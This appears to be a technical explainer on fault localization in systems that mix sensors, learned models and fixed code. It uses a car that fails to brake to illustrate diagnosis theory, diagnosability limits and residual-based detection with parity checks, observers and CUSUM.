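# Fault localization in pipelines that mix sensors, learned components and fixed code

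## What does it mean to say which part of a mixed pipeline failed?

Fault localization means finding the defective part of a system after the whole system has given a bad result. Mechanics, process engineers and programmers all do it. It is harder in a mixed pipeline, where sensor readings or retrieved documents pass through trained models and ordinary programs before the system acts. A car that brakes by itself is one such pipeline. An AI agent is another. Its language model reads search results and requests actions, and the program around the model, called the harness, carries them out. In these systems, the learned components get their behaviour from training on data, while programmers write the fixed code directly.

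### A car that does not brake

A car might have a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The camera feeds a learned object detector, which outputs a list of objects with a confidence score for each. The radar and lidar each supply their own list. Fixed fusion code merges the three lists, keeping an object only if it is in the camera's list and at least one of the others. A fixed rule then applies the brakes if the merged list has an object in the car's path. A designer might require this agreement between sensors because radar echoes that bounce off several surfaces produce ghost objects, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, and braking for ghost objects is also dangerous.

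One day the car does not brake for a stalled van. At least four explanations fit:

- Dirt covers much of the lens, and no detector could find the van in the image.
- The image is sharp, and the detector misses the van anyway.
- The detector lists the van but the fusion code drops it, say because the camera and lidar positions differ by slightly more than the code's matching limit.
- The image has a slight blur that most detectors would tolerate and this one does not.

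The dirty lens and the slight blur differ only in degree, and published measurements cover both. *VALISENS* (2025), which describes a multi-sensor system for automated driving, reports that one detector's mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for how completely and correctly it finds objects) fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. Mild blur can do much less harm. In *SS-SFR* (2024), a test of three vision models on simulated driving scenes, detection stayed largely robust when blur cut average image sharpness by about half.

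### Fault, error, failure

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in one part of a system, such as the dirty lens, a badly trained detector, or a wrong line in the fusion code. A failure is a bad output of the whole system, here the missing brake command. Errors lie between the two. They are wrong values inside the system that may or may not reach its output.

These meanings are close to those in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts, and mud on a lens is not really a malfunction of the camera. Possenti and colleagues still count outside conditions as faults because these also corrupt the sensor's output, and they acknowledge that this usage is broad. Definitions in other fields differ more. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts software-engineering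 definitions in which the error, possibly a human mistake, comes first and the fault is its manifestation in the software. That reverses the order in ISO 26262, where a fault leads to an error. IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a control-engineering glossary, defines a failure as a permanent interruption, so a car that misses one van and then works normally has had a "malfunction" instead.

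Fault detection means deciding whether a fault is present, and fault localization means deciding which part or parts have it. Engineers also call localization "isolation" or "identification", although IFAC reserves "identification" for determining a fault's size and its behaviour over time. A system can tolerate faults well without helping to locate them. Possenti and colleagues observe that fusion methods that rely more on the healthier sensors mask a degraded one but do not by themselves identify it.

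### Four questions in one

"What went wrong?" runs together at least four questions, and a single incident can give each of them a different answer.

Saying which part failed can mean saying where the error first appeared. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) explains that when part A delivers a wrong result to part B, the failure of A is an external fault for B. Tracing the chain back ends at the earliest part whose output was wrong although its input was right. That part is the camera under the dirty-lens explanation and the fusion code under the dropped-van explanation. The answer depends on how the system was divided into parts. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for troubleshooting systems built from several learned components, in which the designers supply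 the list of components and a map, without loops, of what passes to what. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) points out that a detector can miss an object in one frame without harm because harder braking afterwards makes up for it. A crash usually takes a run of misses, so the first wrong frame need not be the one that mattered.

Knowing which part failed doesn't explain why it failed. If the detector missed the van in a sharp image, the cause may be a training set, assembled months earlier, with too few stalled vans. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a companion standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, divides the cause into a triggering condition in the driving situation and a functional insufficiency, the weakness that the condition activates. When an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead, the circumstances that led to the mistake are the trigger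 and the poor recognition is the insufficiency. In the case of the slight blur, the blur is the trigger and the detector's low tolerance of it is the insufficiency. The failure needed both, which makes it an interaction fault (a term that Avižienis and colleagues use differently, for any fault that comes from outside the system).

Which repair would prevent the failure most easily is a separate question, and that repair may belong in a part that worked as its designers intended. If radar and lidar both listed the van, a small change that let those two overrule the camera would have stopped the car under all four explanations. It would also bring back some of the ghosts, so any comparison of repairs should count the new failures each one creates. For a dirty lens, *VALISENS* suggests driver warnings, cleaning requests or a fallback mode of perception, none of which changes the detector.

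Saying which part failed can also mean saying who is responsible. The owner may have neglected the lens, the supplier may have promised a detector that tolerates blur, and the manufacturer may have approved a fusion rule that cannot compensate for a blind camera. No measurement can settle which of them is responsible. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which implies that someone has to make a judgment. When a mistake has led to injury or death, they expect that a board of inquiry or a court will have to decide whether it was professional malpractice.

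### What learned components change

To find where an error first appeared, an investigator has to know what each part should have output. A written requirement, if it is sound, specifies this for the fusion code, but nobody has a complete specification for the detector. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) suggest that tasks such as recognizing a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people learn such categories partly from examples. Partial specifications are still possible. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall can filter out some false detections, but it can't identify pedestrians the detector missed.

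A person who looks at the image can say that a van was there, but further down the pipeline even that check may not be possible. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that learned components that predict how traffic will move or plan a manoeuvre have no ground truth to compare with, only better and worse outputs.

A detector can run exactly as programmed and still miss the van, which makes the cause harder to find. ISO states that hazards can arise in systems free from the faults that ISO 26262 addresses, and that this concerns machine learning in particular. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarizes what the newer standard adds as incomplete requirements and technical limitations, neither of which an investigator can point to as a broken part.

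Outputs also vary by degree. Suppose the detector gives the van a confidence of 0.48 and the fusion code discards anything under 0.50. A slightly higher confidence or a slightly lower threshold would have stopped the car, so one engineer will blame the detector and another the threshold.

Repairing a learned component is also less predictable than repairing fixed code. A programmer who corrects the matching limit knows what else the change affects. Salay and colleagues explain that retraining can produce a different solution even when the training set stays the same, which makes models hard to debug and weakens the conclusions of earlier safety assessments.

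### Bad input or bad model?

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data a learned component was trained on. Suppose the detector was trained only on sharp images and fails on a slightly blurred one. One engineer concludes that the camera delivered a bad image. Another replies that the training set was too narrow, because any car will encounter a little blur and other detectors cope with it. Both engineers have the facts right, but who pays depends on which part is blamed.

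Calling an input "out-of-distribution" does not settle whether the input or the model is at fault, because researchers define the term in incompatible ways. According to *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), most define the distribution from the task and the training data alone, which leaves its boundary unclear. In the paper's example, an image classifier's accuracy falls from 0.937 on ordinary photographs to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 as the brightness rises in steps, with no obvious point at which the images become out-of-distribution. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) likewise finds the outlier label highly subjective for changes of this sort. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and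 makes it depend on the whole training setup, including the model's architecture. Under that definition, the same blurred image can be in distribution for one detector and out of it for another, so the term is nearly a statement about the model, whereas the data-only definition tends to place the fault in the image.

Guérin and colleagues would rather ask whether an input lies within the model's scope, the set of inputs on which the model is right:

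D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, so every input the model gets wrong is out of scope by definition. This includes some inputs that closely resemble the training data, since models also make mistakes on those. Another network f′ will probably have a different scope. The definition is clear and gives a good target for a monitor that has to reject wrong outputs. It doesn't help assign blame, because saying that the blurred image was out of scope only repeats that the detector got it wrong.

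Software that flags unusual inputs cannot determine which part failed either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show that the common methods test whether an input produces atypical features inside the model or an uncertain prediction, not whether it came from a different source. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped so much with those for cats that a standard method scored 0.537 at telling the new images from the familiar ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

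A commitment made in advance is a better basis, at least for assigning responsibility. ISO defines an operational design domain as the specific conditions for which developers design a driving system. If that domain includes slight blur, the developer owes the customer a system that copes with it, whatever the training set contained. A driver who switches the system on outside the domain commits what ISO calls direct misuse.

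### Is a learned component different in kind?

Salay and colleagues, who studied where machine learning breaks the assumptions of the safety standard ISO 26262, concluded that there is "nothing different about the failure analysis of an ML component" and that the standard's existing recommendations apply. They accept that some faults are peculiar to learned components, such as a poor network topology, a flawed learning algorithm or a bad training set. But they argue that these faults can only raise the component's error rate, which leads to an incorrect output for some input, and most software failures already take that form. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) lends some support from practice. Its statistical methods proved largely applicable whatever the underlying technology, with extra care over problems such as over-fitting, where a model learns chance patterns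 in its training data.

Much of the case against comes from other sections of the same 2017 paper, which describe learned components as lacking a full specification, bound to fail occasionally, and liable to come out differently after retraining. ISO 26262 lists 34 development techniques for individual software units, and by the paper's count about 40% of them do not apply to learned components. The standards have since moved towards treating these components separately. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a division in which a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI models, and ISO 26262 still covers the rest of the vehicle's electronics. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered ordinary systematic faults, but says they need different countermeasures.

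Bug records also support this, but less strongly than they appear to. In *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) inspected 386 reported issues from 40 open-source systems. Nearly half of the genuine bugs were machine-learning bugs, and these took more effort to fix. However, they count anything that impairs the learned component as a machine-learning bug, including a problem in an ordinary server channel next to it, so the label does not show where the fault was. They also studied mistakes in the code that builds models, so their data would not include a correctly built detector that misses a van.

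The 2017 argument holds when an analyst reasons forward from a component's failure to its effects. To work out what follows if the detector omits a van, the analyst doesn't need to know why it was omitted. Localization works backward from the missing brake command to a defect, and here the difference between learned components and fixed code matters. A programmer can compare the fusion code with its requirement and find the wrong line after one incident. But a detector that misses one van in a hundred, a rate its developers measured and accepted, will miss some vans with no defect beyond that known rate. Distinguishing it from a detector with a damaged training set requires an error rate over many comparable images, because either could miss a single van.

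### Three kinds of evidence

Investigators can compare outputs that should agree. If radar and lidar both report a van and the camera branch doesn't, the fault is probably in the camera branch, but the comparison doesn't show whether to clean the lens or retrain the detector.

Experimenters can also change one part and hold the rest fixed, for instance by giving the same detector a clean image of the same scene. In the case of the slight blur, the original detector finds the van in a sharp image, but a different detector also finds it in the blurred one. Either change is enough to repair the failure, so the experiment doesn't identify a single faulty part.

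A person or another AI model can also read the record of the run and judge which part failed. If the log holds both the detector's list and the merged list, the reader can see directly that a van on the first is missing from the second. If the van is missing from the detector's list, the reader has to infer why.

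## When can the faulty part be identified at all?

Two different faults sometimes leave exactly the same record, and then engineers cannot identify the failed part from that record. Whether this can happen depends on how the parts connect and what tests the system runs, so engineers can often check for it at the design stage. They call a system diagnosable if its tests or observations are enough to distinguish the possible faults. Most of the theory comes from work on circuits, multiprocessor computers and control systems between the 1960s and the 1990s, and applying it takes some care when one of the parts is a trained model.

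### Conflicts and diagnoses

Diagnosis from first principles starts from a description of how each part behaves when healthy and how the parts connect, together with an observation that contradicts the description. It doesn't use statistics about past faults, unlike an experienced mechanic, who often diagnoses from memory because a certain noise usually means a certain bearing. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, formalized this method in logic. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, independently arrived at the same definition of a diagnosis while building a program to troubleshoot digital circuits.

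A conflict is a set of parts that cannot all be healthy, given what the investigator has observed. If SD is the description of the system and OBS the observations, a set of parts C is a conflict when the statements in

SD ∪ OBS ∪ { healthy(c) : c ∈ C }

contradict one another. A diagnosis is a set of parts that removes every contradiction once the investigator stops assuming those parts are healthy. It must also be minimal, with no part to spare. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, meaning the minimal sets that share at least one part with every conflict. Researchers still use this result, and *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) restates it with later measurements added to the observations.

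In the case of the car that did not brake, suppose that radar and lidar each report a van and the detector's list has none. (The fusion code can wait.) If the camera, the detector and the radar were all healthy, the detector's list would agree with the radar's. It doesn't, so {camera, detector, radar} is a conflict. The disagreement with lidar gives another, {camera, detector, lidar}. The minimal sets that hit both are:

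- {camera}
- {detector}
- {radar, lidar}

Either a faulty camera or a faulty detector would explain both disagreements. A faulty radar would explain only one, so the lidar would also have to be faulty to explain the other.

Comparing more lists will never separate the camera from the detector. Any comparison that uses the detector's list depends on both of them, so every conflict that contains one also contains the other. Replacing the camera with the detector in any diagnosis therefore gives another valid diagnosis. If the manufacturer adds a second lidar that also reports the van, the diagnosis {radar, lidar} grows to {radar, lidar, second lidar}, but {camera} and {detector} both remain valid diagnoses.

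A reliable test of the image alone can separate camera faults from detector faults. If a program measures the image's sharpness and finds it too low, the camera is a conflict by itself, and every diagnosis has to include it. If the image passes the test, the camera is ruled out, and the remaining diagnoses are {detector} and {radar, lidar}. Someone still has to set the sharpness threshold, which determines whether the camera or the detector is blamed when an image is slightly blurred.

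Running a second detector on the same image can resolve the ambiguity, depending on what a healthy detector is required to do. Suppose the second detector finds the van. If healthy detectors must agree on any image they share, then {detector, second detector} is a conflict without the camera in it, and only the original detector could explain everything alone. But if a healthy detector only has to find vans in sharp images, two healthy detectors may disagree about a blurred one. The camera then belongs in that conflict too, and the ambiguity remains.

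Much depends on how "healthy" is defined. De Kleer and Williams stress that their method needs only models of correct behaviour, not a list of the ways each part can break. This is an advantage for a circuit, where one line defines what a multiplier should do. It helps less with a detector, which has no complete specification and an accepted rate of misses. After one of those expected misses, the diagnosis {detector} is correct about where the output went wrong, but retraining or replacing the detector may be the wrong response.

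### Choosing the next test

Investigators rarely have every test result at once. De Kleer and Williams choose the measurement that they expect to leave the least uncertainty, which they measure by the entropy of the remaining diagnoses:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each diagnosis. Suppose the camera and the detector each have a probability of 45%, and {radar, lidar} has 10%. The entropy is 1.37 bits. Checking the radar against a known reflector would leave 0.90 bits on average, because the radar would probably pass and the camera and detector would still be equally likely. Checking the image would leave only 0.38 bits, so it is the better first test.

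The method assumes that a value stays the same once measured, which excludes intermittent faults, such as a detector that misses the van in one frame and finds it in the next. An investigator can avoid this problem by working from the recorded frame, if the car saved it.

### Faults that never become certain

Sometimes the investigator can wait for more evidence. The theory of discrete-event systems describes a machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them, and it can be used to work out whether waiting will help. A log records some of these events, but usually not the faults.

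Sampath and co-authors introduced diagnosability for such systems in 1995. A fault is diagnosable if there is some number n such that, once the fault has happened and n more events have followed, every run of the system that fits the log contains the fault. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems with Uncertain Observations* describes this from the viewpoint of someone monitoring the system, who has a new set of candidate explanations after each logged event. The system is diagnosable if finitely many events always remove the ambiguity.

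A small model of the dirty lens fails this requirement. In the model, mud is the only possible fault, and the log records only whether the camera branch's list agrees with the radar's.

| State | Event | Next state | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | Lists agree | Clean lens | Yes |
| Clean lens | Mud hits the lens | Muddy lens | No |
| Muddy lens | Lists agree | Muddy lens | Yes |
| Muddy lens | Lists disagree | Muddy lens | Yes |

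A single disagreement between the camera branch's list and the radar's would prove that the lens is muddy. But on an empty road both lists are empty, so they agree whether or not the lens is clean. The car can stay on an empty road for any length of time, so no value of n guarantees a disagreement.

Engineers can find such cases by building a diagnoser, another automaton that tracks which states the system could be in after each logged event and whether the fault has happened in each. Schmidt explains in lecture notes from Çankaya University that a fault is diagnosable if and only if the diagnoser has no "indeterminate cycle". This is a loop of diagnoser states that leave open whether the fault has happened, and it corresponds to two loops in the system, one with the fault and one without. The two "lists agree" loops in the lens model are such a pair. The test can take exponential time, but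 a method from 2001 that compares two copies of the model takes only polynomial time.

Changing how the car operates can make the fault diagnosable. If the car has to pass a known target at least once every 500 log entries, a muddy lens must produce a disagreement within 500 entries. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) recommend designing the controller and the diagnostic system together because the controller's design can strongly affect what is diagnosable.

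### How many faults can the tests separate?

*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) studies computers made of several units that test one another. A healthy unit reports correctly on the units it tests, while a faulty unit may report anything. The full set of test results is called the syndrome. A system is k-diagnosable if the syndrome identifies every faulty unit whenever at most k units are faulty.

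This amounts to saying that no two different fault sets of size at most k can share a syndrome. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, write the condition as follows, for any two such sets A and B:

syndrome(A) ∩ syndrome(B) = ∅

Each side is a set of patterns, since a faulty tester can make the same faults produce different results on different occasions.

Suppose five units form a ring and each tests the next. If only unit 1 is faulty, unit 5 reports the fault, units 2, 3 and 4 pass the units they test, and unit 1 may pass or fail unit 2. This pattern is enough to locate any single fault. But if units 1 and 2 are both faulty, unit 1 may pass unit 2, and unit 2 may pass unit 3. The syndrome can then be the same as when only unit 1 is faulty, so the ring is 1-diagnosable but not 2-diagnosable.

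Preparata and colleagues proved two limits on k. In a system with N units,

k ≤ (N − 1)/2

If k were larger, the units could split into two groups, each passing its own members and failing the other's, and the syndrome would not show which group was faulty. Each unit must also have at least k testers. With fewer, all of its testers could be faulty, leaving no reliable test of that unit. The ring of five satisfies the first limit for k = 2 but fails the second, because each unit has only one tester.

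These limits are necessary but not always sufficient. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that they are sufficient if no two units test each other, and gave complete conditions for the general case. The added condition, as stated by Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, is that for every whole number p from 0 to k − 1, each group of N − 2k + p units must test more than p units outside the group. A system with many tests can still fail this condition if some group tests too few units outside itself.

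### From computers to sensors

In a perception system, a monitor can compare the outputs of different modules. If two modules share one comparison and it fails, the monitor can tell that at least one module is wrong but not which one. The formula gives k ≤ 1/2, so k is 0. With three modules compared pairwise, k is 1. A single faulty module fails both of its comparisons while the other two modules still agree, so each single fault produces a different pattern of failed comparisons.

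The camera branch, the radar and the lidar form such a trio. A problem arises when the engineer counts the camera and the detector as separate parts, which is necessary for repairing the car. The following table shows the syndrome of each single fault, assuming that every test works and the fault affects the current scene.

| Faulty part | Image test | Camera branch vs radar | Camera branch vs lidar | Radar vs lidar |
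|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Detector | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Lidar | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Without the image test, the camera and the detector have the same syndrome, so k is 0. Counting alone would suggest that k is above 0, since there are four parts, each involved in at least two comparisons. Antonante and colleagues avoid this mistake in their theorem by assuming that each test covers exactly two failure modes (the specific ways in which a module or its output can go wrong). That assumption does not hold here, because a comparison between the camera branch and the radar covers three parts. With the image test included, all the rows differ and k is 1.

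A check for the fusion code is easier to add, because a separate program can recompute the merged list from the written requirement and test that code alone.

### When the assumptions fail

All of this assumes that the designer has listed the possible faults. Reiter acknowledges that the theory cannot handle bridge faults, which are unintended connections between wires in a circuit, because it needs a fixed list of the components that might fail. A car could have a similar problem if the clocks of its camera and lidar drifted apart. Each sensor's output would be correct for the moment it was recorded, but the two outputs would still disagree. Antonante and colleagues argue that the assumption is not restrictive because a designer can always add a generic "unknown failure mode" to any module or output. That keeps the mathematics valid, but an unknown mode is only useful if some test responds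 to it, and it is hard to design a test for a fault that nobody has thought of.

The guarantee also depends on how comparisons behave when both modules are wrong. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers trained on similar data that assign the same wrong label, so a comparison between them passes. Their theorem allows for this as long as there are no more than k faults. Beyond k, the monitor can identify the wrong module. If two of three modules make the same mistake, their outputs match each other and differ from the healthy module's. A single fault in the healthy module would produce the same syndrome, so a monitor that assumes one fault will identify the healthy module as faulty.

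De Kleer and Williams are more cautious about agreement. When two predictions coincide, they conclude nothing about whether the parts involved are healthy, since a faulty part may behave correctly on the current inputs. Comparisons between perception modules can also pass when a module is faulty. For example, a test that only counts objects will pass if the detector misses the van but reports a nonexistent object elsewhere. Antonante and colleagues call a test that may pass even with one fault present a "Weaker-OR" and describe it as the easiest kind to build. If all the tests are of this kind, they could all pass whatever the faults, just as they would in a healthy system, so k is 0. Antonante and colleagues assume tests of this kind for the deterministic monitor in their own driving experiments, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

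Many practical tests also give random false alarms and miss some faults at random. If every result is possible under every fault, all fault sets share syndromes, and k-diagnosability becomes too strict to be useful. Antonante and colleagues therefore offer a statistical guarantee instead. If a monitor makes an average of ĥ mistakes per run on W labelled runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected number of mistakes per run is at most

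ĥ + N √( ln(2/δ) / (2W) )

where N is the number of failure modes and a mistake means getting the state of one of them wrong. For a system with four failure modes, it takes about 2,950 runs to bring the added term down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. Someone has to know the true faults in each of those runs. The calculation also treats the monitor as fixed, so the runs must be separate from its training data, and it covers future runs only if they come from the same distribution. Retraining the detector could change that distribution.

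### Why the smallest explanation can mislead

Reiter's definition of a diagnosis includes a preference for small explanations, which he called the "Principle of Parsimony". Without it, an investigator could explain any failure by declaring every part faulty. Reiter requires a diagnosis to be minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts, but it need not have the fewest parts possible. For example, {radar, lidar} and {camera} can both be minimal diagnoses of the same failure. The deterministic monitor of Antonante and colleagues searches for the set with the fewest faults, so it would discard {radar, lidar} in favor of {camera}.

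The usual justification for preferring fewer faults is that parts fail independently. De Kleer and Williams compute the initial probability of a set of faults D on this assumption, by multiplying the failure probability p of each part in D by the probability 1 − p that each remaining part is healthy:

P(D) = ∏ p(c) for c in D × ∏ (1 − p(c)) for c not in D

If each of the four parts independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, a fault in the camera alone is 99 times as likely as faults in just the radar and lidar. Now suppose the radar and lidar sit behind the same bumper, and on one car in fifty a parking accident has turned both. Both might then place a van parked at the roadside in the car's own lane, while the camera and detector correctly show the lane as empty. The pair of faults is now about twice as likely as a faulty camera. De Kleer and Williams say their approach could be extended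 to dependent faults, but that this would need "voluminous data".

Even in a simple circuit, the next measurement can rule out a small diagnosis. Reiter analyses a circuit in which three multipliers feed two adders, and one multiplier supplies both adders. Each adder should output 12, but one outputs 10. There are four minimal diagnoses: that adder alone, one multiplier alone, and two pairs of parts. A technician who prefers the smallest diagnosis would replace the adder or the multiplier. Then the output of the shared multiplier is measured as 5, which rules out all four diagnoses because each predicted either 4 or 6. Four new diagnoses replace them, each with three faulty parts. Each includes either the suspect adder or the suspect multiplier, so the technician may well have replaced a faulty part, but the circuit still would not work.

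A search for the smallest explanation can also end in a tie, as it does between {camera} and {detector}. Software that returns a single answer will pick one of them for reasons unrelated to the car. Antonante and colleagues note that constraint programming, unlike the integer programming they used, can list every set of faults that fits the syndrome. An investigator needs that list to decide on a repair.

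Parts left out of the list of minimal diagnoses may still be faulty. As de Kleer and Williams point out, adding more faulty parts to a valid explanation gives another valid explanation. For example, if the lens is dirty and the detector is also badly trained, a mechanic who only cleans the lens will return a car that still misses vans.

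## How do residuals point to a faulty sensor?

When a car's wheel sensor and radar report different speeds, engineers can often use a calculation to find which is wrong, avoiding the cost and weight of a third speed sensor. Engine torque, brake pressure and the slope of the road largely determine how a car's speed changes, so a program can calculate the expected speed and compare it with each sensor's reading. Engineers call this analytical redundancy, because a known relation between measurements replaces a duplicate sensor. A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value predicted from other measurements or a model. It should stay close to zero while everything is working properly.

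Aircraft designers took up the idea early. NASA's F-8 research jet carried some of its control sensors in pairs, and a program used analytical redundancy to find the first sensor to fail in a pair. *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (Chow, Lou and colleagues, 1984) called this by far the most successful flight test of such methods up to then.

### Reading the pattern

Suppose the wheel sensor reads 20.1 m/s, the radar reads 14.0 m/s, and a motion model gives 20.3 m/s. The model estimates speed from torque, brake pressure and slope, without using either speed sensor. Engineers count any residual larger than 1 m/s, in either direction, as a disagreement.

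| Residual | Value (m/s) | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel − radar | 6.1 | 1 |
| Wheel − model | −0.2 | 0 |
| Radar − model | −6.3 | 1 |

The pattern is (1,0,1). To interpret it, engineers prepare a signature table of the syndromes that single faults should produce:

| Faulty source | Wheel − radar | Wheel − model | Radar − model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
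| Radar | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a radar fault matches the residuals. The "model" row covers everything that goes into the calculation, so a bad torque reading or the wrong weight for a loaded car would also appear there.

Two simultaneous faults generally give (1,1,1). If the wheel sensor had also failed and read 17.0, the residuals would be 3.0, −3.3 and −6.3. Faults in the wheel sensor and model, or in the radar and model, would give the same pattern, so the pattern does not show which pair failed. Three sources compared with one another are only 1-diagnosable, as the theory in the previous section predicts.

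Some patterns match no row. Only two of the three residuals are independent, because the first minus the second plus the third is always zero. With readings of 20.7, 19.6 and 20.1, the residuals are 1.1, 0.6 and −0.5, and the pattern is (1,0,0). All three sources are within about a metre per second of one another, so it is sensible to wait for more readings.

### Parity checks

Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, split the task into generating residuals and making decisions from them. Their parity-space method generates residuals from readings taken at different times, while an earlier version from 1977 used relations between readings at a single moment. The method starts from a linear model of the healthy system:

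x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k)

Here x is the state of the system at step k, u the known inputs and y the sensor readings. Nobody measures the whole state directly, so the aim is to combine readings in a way that makes it cancel. Stacking the last s + 1 readings into one vector Y, and the inputs into U, gives

Y = O x(k−s) + H U, where O stacks C, CA, …, CAˢ

and H collects the effects of the inputs. Engineers look for a vector v with vᵀO = 0. The residual is then

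r(k) = vᵀ (Y − H U)

In a healthy, noise-free system it is zero whatever the state was. The parity space is the set of all such vectors v.

For the car, let the state be its speed, the sensor the wheel sensor, and the input the acceleration calculated from torque, brakes and slope, with ten steps per second. Then A = 1, B = 0.1, C = 1 and D = 0. With s = 1, O is the column (1, 1), and v = (−1, 1) cancels it:

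r(k) = y(k) − y(k−1) − 0.1 u(k−1)

If the car is braking at 2 m/s², the wheel reading should fall by 0.2 m/s at each step. A sudden extra drop of 6 m/s gives a residual of −6 m/s. But if the reading then stays 6 m/s too low, it still changes by the right amount at each step, so the residual returns to zero. A monitor that uses this check therefore has to store the alarm.

The equation can also give a false alarm if the model is slightly wrong. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1985), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, illustrate this with two sensors that measure the same quantity on different scales, so that y₂ = a y₁ and the natural residual is y₂ − a y₁. If engineers know a only to within a range, no single check gives a zero residual with healthy sensors for every possible value of a. Chow and Willsky had looked for the check whose residual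 with healthy sensors is smallest in the worst case, a minimax problem that is hard to compute. Lou and colleagues instead apply one standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, to a list of plausible models to rank the checks from most to least robust. Chow and colleagues point out that a less robust check may still be worth keeping if it is extremely sensitive to a particular fault.

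### Observers

An observer is a simulation that runs alongside the real system and uses the sensor readings to correct itself. *Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER* (2018), a paper on small power sources connected to the grid, gives the usual equations, in which x̂ is the estimated state:

dx̂/dt = (A − LC) x̂ + B u + L y

r = C x̂ − y

The gain L sets how strongly the readings correct the simulation. Engineers choose it so that A − LC is stable, which makes any initial error in the estimate die away. In a healthy system the residual then goes to zero.

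A persistent sensor fault can fade from this residual too. In the car example, again with L = 1 per second, if the wheel sensor suddenly starts reading 6.1 m/s too low, the residual jumps to 6.1 m/s. The observer then corrects its estimate towards the faulty reading, and after 1.8 seconds the residual is back under the 1 m/s threshold. A smaller gain would keep the residual above the threshold for longer, but the observer would also take longer to recover from errors in its own estimate.

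In *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, Gustafsson (2005) compared parity checks with residuals from a Kalman filter, an observer whose gain comes from the noise statistics. He found the two designs more or less equivalent.

### Thresholds and delay

Real residuals are never exactly zero. Gustafsson simulated an electric motor with two residuals, each designed to react to only one of two faults. The residuals identified both faults correctly without noise, but they were extremely sensitive to even slight measurement noise.

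He therefore derives the threshold from the false-alarm rate that engineers are willing to accept. For two residuals, scaled so that their noise is independent and has unit variance, the length of the residual vector should exceed

h = √(−2 ln P)

before the monitor raises an alarm, where P is the probability of a false alarm in one test. If P is 0.1%, h is 3.7, and a monitor that runs ten tests a second will give a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Reducing P to one in a million raises h to 5.3 and stretches the interval to about 28 hours, but the monitor will then miss some faults that the lower threshold would have caught.

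Accumulating evidence over several readings can catch small, lasting faults without so many false alarms. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + z(i) − k)

Here z(i) is the latest residual divided by the standard deviation of its noise. The total stays near zero while the residuals are only noise and rises once they shift upwards. A second total tracks downward shifts. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a text on industrial quality control, recommends setting k to half the size, in standard deviations, of the shift the user wants to detect quickly.

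Suppose the noise in the wheel−radar residual is Gaussian with a standard deviation of a third of a metre per second, and a radar fault shifts it by the same amount. With k = 0.5, the averages are approximately as follows:

| Test | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to notice the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One reading over 1 m/s | 370 | 44 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 4 | 170 | 8 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 5 | 470 | 10 |

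With its alarm level at 5, CUSUM detects the fault sooner than the simple threshold and raises fewer false alarms. Lowering the level to 4 shortens the delay by two readings but nearly triples the false alarms. When engineers know how the readings behave both before and after the fault, no test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. That average can still be a poor guide. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* mentions tests that detect real changes after a finite delay even though their average time to a false alarm is infinite.

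### Satellite navigation

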